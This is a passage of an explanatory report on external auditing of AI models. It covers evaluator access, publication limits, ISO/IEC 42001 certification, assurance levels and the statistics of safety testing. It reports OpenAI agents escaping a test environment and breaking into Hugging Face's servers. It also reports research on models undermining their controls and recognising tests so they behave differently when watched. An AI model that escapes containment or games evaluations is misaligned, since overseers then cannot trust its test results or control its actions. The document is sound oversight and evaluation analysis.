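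Two years later, practice had changed little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most assessors still had the same access as ordinary users. The few who saw a model before launch rarely got it more than a few weeks ahead, and some had only days. Tests run through the programming interface could also give misleading results, because companies sometimes updated a model in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker one when their servers were busy, without telling anyone. In a few pilots, METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the government testing centres in the United States and Britain had more access, seeing some combination of raw reasoning, versions without safeguards and a limited set of internal documents. Brundage and colleagues knew of only one interview with company staff.

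Early access also tended to mean access to the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, well before there was a finished model to test. Apollo Research was preparing to work inside AI companies when it published this, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the timing of the hack supports it.

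Two developers have since let assessors in. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because METR is there by Anthropic's agreement, while a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

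OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look into whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **METR** will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.
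- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire project looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. He calls the partners credible and welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September.

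*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw reasoning, many transcripts of past runs and the company's written arguments for its models' safety. OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That is a valuable concession, because readers can learn a lot from what was refused.

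### Why developers set limits, and how to work within them

Security is the best reason to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and every extra person with access gives thieves another way to reach the weights. Attackers also target assessors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a large amount of its credit for querying public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

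Developers also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish details of its computing power and training. An assessor who works for several rivals could also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Privacy matters most for the logs. A companion chatbot's logs contain conversations about suicide, sex and illness, and the law may forbid the company to hand them over.

Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers as a precedent. In a merger, a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in a closed physical or digital room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. An AI assessor can likewise work at the developer's offices on the developer's machines, as Transluce will, so that no sensitive file leaves the building. But the developer may then be able to see the assessor's test questions and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues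 therefore want secure environments that the developer cannot observe, and a promise from the developer not to keep test material or train on it.

Special hardware may eventually protect the secrets of both the assessor and the company. A "secure enclave" is a sealed part of a chip that can run a private test on a private model without revealing either one to the other party. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

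Disclosing information in stages is simpler. The assessor can start with summaries and ask for the originals where something looks wrong. Alternatively, one member of the team can read the most sensitive files under a stricter agreement and confirm to the rest that the summary is fair. For the chatbot's logs, the assessor could draw 500 conversation numbers at random and have the company strip out names before handing over the text. In all these arrangements, it is important that the assessor chooses which items to open, because an assessor may learn less from the originals of files the developer picked out than from redacted versions of files drawn at random.

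Developers will still refuse some requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that the assessor draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its records. This seems right, provided an independent arbitrator decides what counts as a good reason. Without the adverse inference, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse access than to grant it.

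### Who controls publication

An assessor with extensive access may still be allowed to publish very little. Anthropic, however, has given up any right to block METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models, according to Сизов. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

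OpenAI keeps more control. It will see Transluce's report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so the phrase could cover most of the evidence. Transluce has editorial control over the rest and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company, will read the full version.

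Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo Research is right that the worst risks may arise before release, this rule keeps the public from seeing the findings that embedding was supposed to produce. A delay could be justified, because an account of how to make an unreleased model misbehave could help an attacker. Allowing publication after release, or after a fixed number of months, would address that concern without hiding the findings permanently.

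The rule on conversations with staff is also restrictive. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to disclose such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. The rule is sensible in that one engineer's casual remark may be wrong, but a company would hesitate to confirm an employee's report that a manager ignored a warning. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

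In Illinois, developers will redact their own audit reports. Neither Illinois nor OpenAI lets an outsider overrule a redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, and a signed statement from the auditor that any published summary is fair. The statement would add almost no work or expense and should be a condition of every private assessment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much an assessor depends on the people it talks to. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

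The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

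OpenAI rejects this. It said it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It gave the same account in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what they had shared or with whom.

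Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. But the dismissals could harm later assessments even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to an assessor, but not what the colleague did wrong, will probably say as little as possible. Assessors can learn some things only through interviews, so an assessment that relies on interviews with frightened staff is less reliable than it appears.

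Clear rules about what staff may tell the assessor would help both sides. Before an assessment starts, the developer could give staff a written list of what they must not disclose, let them discuss everything else, and promise not to punish anyone for what they tell the assessor within those limits. The assessor could interview staff without their managers present and report any sign of pressure. A law could also protect staff who answer an authorised assessor's questions, as whistleblower laws protect people who go to a regulator.

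### An audit of practice: ISO/IEC 42001

Access to staff and documents also lets an assessor check how a company works, without necessarily testing a model. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It describes a "management system" for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI work. To comply, a company must assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, train staff, monitor results, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, records of system events and dealings with suppliers.

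A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies in addition to the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems. Their auditors must understand AI and its risks, and must spend enough time on each audit. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, oversee the certification bodies. Before accrediting one, they review its files and watch some of its audits, and they keep checking afterwards. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a careful buyer will check whether an accredited body issued the certificate.

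Suppose a company with 150 staff runs a companion chatbot. It first chooses the scope, which might be "development and operation of the chatbot" and could leave out a voice product it is still building. It then writes a statement of which controls it applies and why it has left out any others.

The certification body first reads the company's documents to see whether the company is ready for an audit visit. Its auditors visit a few weeks later. The company's written procedure requires an assessment of possible harms, a self-harm test and approval by the head of safety before every update to the chatbot. The auditors pick ten of the 40 updates released last year, ask for the records of each and question the people who did the work. The records are complete for nine of the updates. The head of safety approved the tenth two days after its release.

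The auditors record this as a minor nonconformity, and the company has to find the cause and plan a correction. If several updates had gone out untested, the auditors would probably have recorded a major nonconformity, and the company would have had to fix the problem before it could get a certificate. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the company. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter visit at least once a year.

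The company can now show that it has a process and that staff followed it in the sampled cases, apart from one late approval. But the sample is small enough to miss failures. If 4 of the 40 updates had gone out untested and the auditors picked ten at random, they would have a 30% chance of seeing none of the four. Doubling the sample to 20 would cut that to about 5%.

A larger sample would not show whether the self-harm test was any good. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on harmful replies, so a certificate does not mean that the chatbot is safe. The general rules for certification forbid a company from using the certificate to suggest that its product is certified.

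The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company that cannot produce test records for its own releases is unlikely to be managing the risk well. Certification also makes companies keep records that a more thorough assessor will need later. But the client chooses and pays the certification body, as plants in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. An accreditation body that watches a few audits by appointment also provides a weaker check than unannounced repeat visits would.

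Leading AI developers have used the standard too. Schellman, which Desai runs, certified Anthropic's management system in January 2025. Twenty-one months later, Anthropic still invited METR in to investigate questions about model behaviour and risk that certifying a management system cannot resolve.

### Grading the strength of an audit

The term "independent audit" can refer to a certificate issued after a few days of reading records or to a report written after months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such assessments. Brundage runs AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if developers adopted the scheme.

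Each level ties the strength of the conclusion to the assessor's access and time. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; programming interface to several versions, raw reasoning, a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
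| 2, moderate | Several months; some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews, unredacted safety arguments | The assessor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release rule this time | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all weights and training data, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips | Several million dollars a year |
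| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, the assessor can catch mistakes and carelessness but largely assumes that the company is not lying. At level 3, the assessor looks for deception, and someone other than the company must fund the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

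On this scale, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would probably count as level 1 with some level 2 access. Apollo Research's four months, with access to training data and several checkpoints, come closer to level 2, and METR's work at Anthropic may too. None of the three organisations has the authority to examine whatever it chooses over a period of years.

The scheme also guards against some mistakes that more time and access alone would not prevent. An assessor can examine a company's flagship product thoroughly and never learn of a riskier model that staff use internally. It can approve a model whose filters the company loosens a week later. It can find the public service secure while the servers that hold the weights are easy to break into. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to look at the company as a whole and to state in each report which of these problems they have not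 ruled out. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also argues that access alone does not make assessors' results useful.

Buyers could easily mistake an assurance level for a safety grade. The level describes how confident the assessor is, so an assessor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor. If companies advertise "level 2" as a badge, buyers will make this mistake. A report should state the finding before the level, as in "safeguards adequate for cyberattacks, moderate assurance".

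The scale also starts too high for ordinary products. A level 1 audit would cost at least 12 times the $25,000 that Virginia's officials budgeted to review one AI project, and a small chatbot company could not afford it. Such companies need a cheaper assessment that still tests the product, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not do because it covers only records. This assessment could be a standard set of automated conversations with a brief check of records.

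## What tests of a model can and cannot establish

A set of automated conversations can show that a chatbot sometimes gives harmful replies, and it can set an upper limit on how often that happens. A customer who reads "no harmful replies found" may wrongly assume that the test has shown the chatbot to be incapable of giving one.

### Proving that a failure exists, is rare or is impossible

One example proves that a failure exists. If an assessor has a transcript in which the companion chatbot from the Virginia example encourages a user to hurt herself, no number of good replies can disprove the failure. The assessor should confirm that the transcript comes from the version under assessment and that a clinician agrees the reply is harmful. It should also rerun the prompt, because engineers will want to know whether the chatbot gives that reply every time or once in 50 attempts. But even if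 the chatbot fails every time on that prompt, the assessor learns little about how many users will encounter the failure.

To find out how common the failure is, the assessor needs a sample of conversations. Suppose the limit is 1 harmful reply in 10,000 at-risk conversations, and the assessor runs 20,000 and finds eight harmful replies. A chatbot exactly at the limit would give two on average, and eight or more in only about one such check in 900, so the assessor can be confident that this chatbot exceeds its limit. Showing that a chatbot stays below the limit usually takes more conversations, because a small sample could easily contain no harmful replies by luck.

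No finite test can prove that a capability is absent. A claim that a model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent covers every prompt that anyone could write and every tool they could connect to the model, while a test covers only what the testers tried. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model reveals a capability only in response to very rare prompts, testers are almost as likely to find nothing as they would be if the model lacked the capability. A clean result is then very weak evidence that the capability is absent.

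A better search can still make it more plausible that a model lacks a capability. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a test of the same method on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a red team's method finds dangerous help in 90% of models that can give it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that can't. When the method finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely from a model without the capability as from one with it. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. Readers therefore need the false-alarm rate as well as the success rate. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

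An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has also run only one trial in this sense. For a second trial, somebody else would have to start from the beginning.

Several developers faced this problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This seems sensible when nobody can show that a capability is absent, but the case for safety then depends on the safeguards, which also need testing.

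### The ceiling from a clean test

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply with probability p in each at-risk conversation, and the conversations are independent of each other. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The assessor looks for the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

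The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is the 95% upper limit on the harm rate, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the assessor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

If an assessor runs 1,000 conversations and finds no harmful replies, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 0.30%, about 30 times the permitted 0.01%. To support a limit of 0.01%, the assessor needs about 29,960 conversations with no harmful replies.

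Even a chatbot that is safer than the limit can often fail this test. One that gives harmful replies at half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of completing 29,960 conversations without a harmful reply. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. The assessor could allow one harmful reply in exchange for a longer test of about 47,400 conversations, which would raise the first chatbot's chance of passing to 31%. A licensing authority should decide whether to allow this before testing starts. Otherwise, an assessor that finds one failure in 29,960 conversations can keep testing until the results look better.

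A test that finds no harmful replies is much more informative about common harms than rare ones. Kaur compares pairs of models in which one gives harmful replies half as often as the other. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test called AdvBench, a model with a 0.5% rate is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful replies as a model with a 1% rate. But a model with a 0.05% rate is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one with a 0.1% rate. Kaur also reviewed eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough for a result with no harmful replies to support the claim that a model's rate is at most 1%, if the prompts were independent, and none could support a limit of 0.1%.

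### Similar prompts count for less

Assessors rarely write thousands of unrelated conversations. A team might write 300 scenarios, such as a student who has failed an exam or a man whose partner has left, and use software to produce ten variants of each with different names and wording, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, a test with no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.10%.

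They are not independent, because a chatbot that handles one version of the exam scenario well will probably handle the other nine well too. Statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation, which is 0 if variants of a scenario are no more alike in their results than unrelated prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. For groups of equal size, the "design effect" is:

design effect = 1 + (variants per scenario − 1) × correlation

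With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 prompts count as about 545 independent ones, and the ceiling rises to 0.55%. The correction certainly raises the ceiling, but as Kaur points out, putting this smaller number into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, and a careful report would use a statistical model of the groups themselves.

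Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was about 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Adding more variants soon stops helping. With 300 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 600, even if the software writes a million variants. The assessor needs new scenarios, which people have to spend time writing. To support the limit of 1 in 10,000 with ten variants of each scenario, the assessor would need about 16,500 scenarios.

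If the chatbot passes every conversation, the assessor also cannot calculate the correlation between variants' results, because the results don't vary. The assessor then has to use a figure from earlier versions, other chatbots or a pilot test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence from medical trials that pilots are usually too small to measure the correlation precisely, and warns that standard error bars are too narrow when there are few groups. An assessor that wants a favourable result could choose a low figure and nobody could prove it wrong, so the licensing authority might do better to set a default.

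### When the grader is wrong

If two clinicians each spent two minutes on 29,960 replies, the grading would take about 2,000 hours. Assessors therefore use another AI model as the grader, and it makes mistakes. It may flag a harmless reply, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. For harmful replies, it becomes:

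true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

If the grader flags 2% of replies, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones and misses 20% of harmful ones, the corrected rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. To use the formula, the assessor needs a sample of replies that people have also graded, with enough harmful ones to measure how many the grader misses.

When harm is very rare, false positives outnumber the real cases. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would flag about 30 in 30,000, while a chatbot at the limit would give three harmful ones. Clinicians can read 30 replies in an hour, so this is manageable. Misses are worse because nobody checks the replies that the grader passes. If it misses 20% of harmful replies, the assessor needs about 37,400 clean conversations instead of 29,960. The miss rate is also an estimate. If the grader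 missed 20 of 100 known harmful replies, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 29%, so a cautious assessor would run about 42,200 conversations.

The table shows the combined effect of these corrections, assuming ten variants per scenario, a correlation of 0.5 and a grader that misses 20% of harmful replies.

| Limit to support | Clean trials if independent | Clean trials with similar prompts | Clean trials with similar prompts and grader misses |
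|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 1,640 | about 2,060 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 16,500 | about 20,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 165,000 | about 206,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 1.65 million | about 2.06 million |

The correction does not make estimates from a bad grader reliable. If the grader wrongly flagged 30% of harmless replies and missed 50% of harmful ones, the assessor would divide by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction can also mislead badly when an assessor measures a weak grader's error rates on one set of data and applies them to another. For example, a grader that clinicians checked on short, explicit conversations may miss far more harmful replies in long, ambiguous ones.

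Asking the same AI grader again doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that they mostly repeated their mistakes, so ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones. Human grading is still hard to replace for difficult judgements. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human grades directly, although an AI grader was on an easier task.

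### Test conversations and real ones

All these ceilings apply only to the kind of conversation tested. If the assessor's scenarios include only users who say plainly that they want to die, finding no failures does not show how the chatbot treats a user who jokes about it or hints at it over several weeks.

A small gap in a test's coverage can hide enough harmful replies to reach the limit. Suppose 5% of real at-risk conversations are long ones full of hints, the test contains none of them, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 in 500 of them. Those conversations alone would produce harmful replies in 1 in 10,000 of all at-risk conversations, which is the most the limit allows. More testing on the other 95% would not reveal the problem.

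Kaur compared two public safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The tests may still be realistic for their purpose, because the queries came from ordinary users and a test of misuse ought to resemble the prompts of attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with, and thinks building one should come before making existing tests longer.

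### What a pass is worth

A buyer wants to know how likely a verified product is to meet the requirements. That depends on the test and on what share of the applicants were compliant to begin with.

Suppose 100 companies apply and 80 of them comply. The assessment passes 95% of compliant applicants, which is 76 companies, and 40% of the others, which is eight. In total 84 pass, and 76 of those comply, so a pass raises the chance of compliance from 80% to about 90%. In general, Bayes' rule gives:

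chance of compliance after a pass = (0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.90

That is a modest gain, and most of the buyer's confidence comes from the high share of applicants that already comply. If only half complied, a pass would leave the buyer about 70% sure of an applicant's compliance. This matters when a government makes a voluntary scheme compulsory. Careful companies are more likely to volunteer, so the label could become less reliable once every company has to apply, even if the test stays the same.

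Passing fewer non-compliant products does the most to raise a buyer's confidence in a pass. If only 10% of non-compliant products passed, the buyer could be 97% sure that a product that passed was compliant. If lenient assessors passed 80% of them, the buyer could be only 83% sure and would have learned almost nothing from the assessment. A second assessment by an independent team would raise the original 90% to about 96%, but only if the two teams make unrelated mistakes. If they use the same prompts and the same grader, the eight non-compliant products may all pass again.

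Whether 90% is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is safe should be at least 100 to 1. In the example, a pass gives odds of 9.5 to 1. To reach 100 to 1 from the same starting point, the assessment could pass no more than about 4% of non-compliant products. Odds of 9.5 to 1 might be tolerable for a companion chatbot if somebody watches for problems after release, but accepting them would be reckless for a model that might help to start an epidemic.

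### Models that succeed once but not every time

The figures in the Bayes example are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of how often AI assessments pass unsafe products. There is better evidence on how much a result depends on the way the assessor runs the test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and asked each model every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would get a question right on a single try, and how often it would get 16 out of 16 if asked all four questions in a group four times each.

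The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter consistency measure. Small differences between models also became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. Part of that gap came from Opus 5.5's refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. A test for self-harm risk might count some refusals as successes, so a report needs to define failure before it gives a rate.

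If a model's mistakes were random, 97% accuracy on single tries would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. But a model that failed one question in a group often answered the other three correctly every time, and the correlation within groups was only 0.09 to 0.20 among the 12 best models. At those correlations, the 3,000 chatbot prompts would support a ceiling of between 0.18% and 0.28%, instead of 0.55%. It is not known whether harmful replies cluster in the same way as counting mistakes.

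These scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors are hardly relevant to a text chatbot. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single attempt, but the researchers did not test whether people answered consistently. The study's method is more useful to an assessor than its scores. A chatbot that replies safely to one version of a scenario should also have to do so when that version is repeated and when it is changed slightly.

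*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar problem in safety tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It ran each prompt 20 times and took the majority result as correct. A single run gave a different verdict from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs cut this to 5%. An assessor of a companion chatbot should count every harmful reply rather than rely on the majority result, because a chatbot that gives a suicidal user six harmful replies out of 20 is dangerous even though most of its replies are safe.

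### Settings, tools and effort

A model may score poorly because the tester ran it under poor conditions. Models do better with more computing time and with suitable software tools and prompts, and researchers call the work of finding these "elicitation". In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% for consistency at its lowest reasoning setting and 67.6% at its highest. Either score reported alone would reflect the setting as much as the model.

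The effect can be larger for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models large computing budgets and several attempts but used a simple agent set-up, and describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what the models could do.

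Under-elicitation of dangerous capabilities makes a model look safer than it is. A criminal group may spend months building tools around a model that an assessor tested for two weeks. The assessor should therefore use the strongest methods its time and budget allow, and report how much of each it spent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests studying a few difficult tasks closely, since one success shows that a model can do a task and large samples are needed only to measure average performance.

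Assessors should test an ordinary product at the settings its users get. If a company runs its chatbot at a low reasoning setting to save money, the assessor should use that setting too, even if a higher one would give better replies. Test scores can also overstate how good a product is when developers train for the tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* gives the example of a model that always guesses, which raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at helping doctors decide.

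### Models that recognise a test

Assessors assume that a model behaves in tests as it would with real users, and that assumption has become less safe. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of commercial models, newer versions did better than older ones.

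This measures what models can do when asked directly. It does not show that they think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers, adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

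If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 clean conversations may be no more informative about real use than 300. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable a test is and publishing the score next to the safety result. This would help readers judge the result, although a recognisable test does not prove that the model behaved differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A licensing scheme should let assessors decline for this reason, since an assessor that must choose between pass and fail will be tempted to overstate what it knows.

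### Making the result more reliable

Secret test questions stop a developer from training its model to pass. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private, and Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain such collections. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for public testing instead. Taylor, who helped to set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, points to cryptography, where public standards earned trust because anyone could examine them. But a model, unlike a cipher, can memorise published test questions. A good compromise is to publish the method, the grading rules and a sample of questions, and let a second assessor inspect the rest. The assessor would also need to replace questions regularly, in case the developer sees them during testing.

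Data from real use deal with several problems at once. Conversations drawn at random from different users are more varied than ten versions of one scenario, they reflect real use, and a model is less likely to treat them as a test. If a chatbot has 2 million at-risk conversations a year, sampling 2,500 a month would give the assessor 30,000. The assessor still has to find the at-risk conversations, and software that looks for obvious distress will miss the same hints the chatbot missed. Data from real use also come too late to protect the first users. To reduce that problem, an assessor could take real conversations with an older version, remove the last reply and have the new version write it before release. For a risk such as a biological attack, assessors cannot wait for evidence from real use.

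Repeated trials reveal failures that appear only some of the time, and repeating the whole assessment after an update shows whether the update broke something that used to work. Repetition adds little expense once the assessor has built the test, but it also adds little to the variety of scenarios. An assessor with a fixed budget should therefore probably run each prompt a few times and spend the rest on new scenarios.

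The easiest improvement is to publish the numbers behind a verdict. If 14 of 3,000 replies are harmful, the rate is 0.47%, which rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the report also gives the number of trials and how the rate was rounded. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. That rate came from Anthropic, which reported four harmful results among 328 prompts to Claude 2, an early model. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, which is the figure that would matter to users.

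In a clear verdict on the companion chatbot, the assessor might give the version and settings tested and report finding no harmful reply in 3,000 conversations built from 300 scenarios. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 and a grader that misses 20% of harmful replies, the assessor would also state with 95% confidence that the rate for conversations of this kind is below 0.68%. With 2 million at-risk conversations a year, that could still mean up to about 13,700 harmful replies, while the licence allows 200.

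## What a verification changes in law and business, and how it is withdrawn

Suppose an IVO verifies the companion chatbot for self-harm risk, and a user is later badly hurt after a harmful reply. The user's family sues the company that runs the chatbot. The law determines how much the verification helps the company.

### From no effect to a condition of sale

If a legislature does not specify the legal effect of a verification, a court may still hear about it, and the judge and jury then decide what it is worth. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out in 2025 that courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, quotes their letter.

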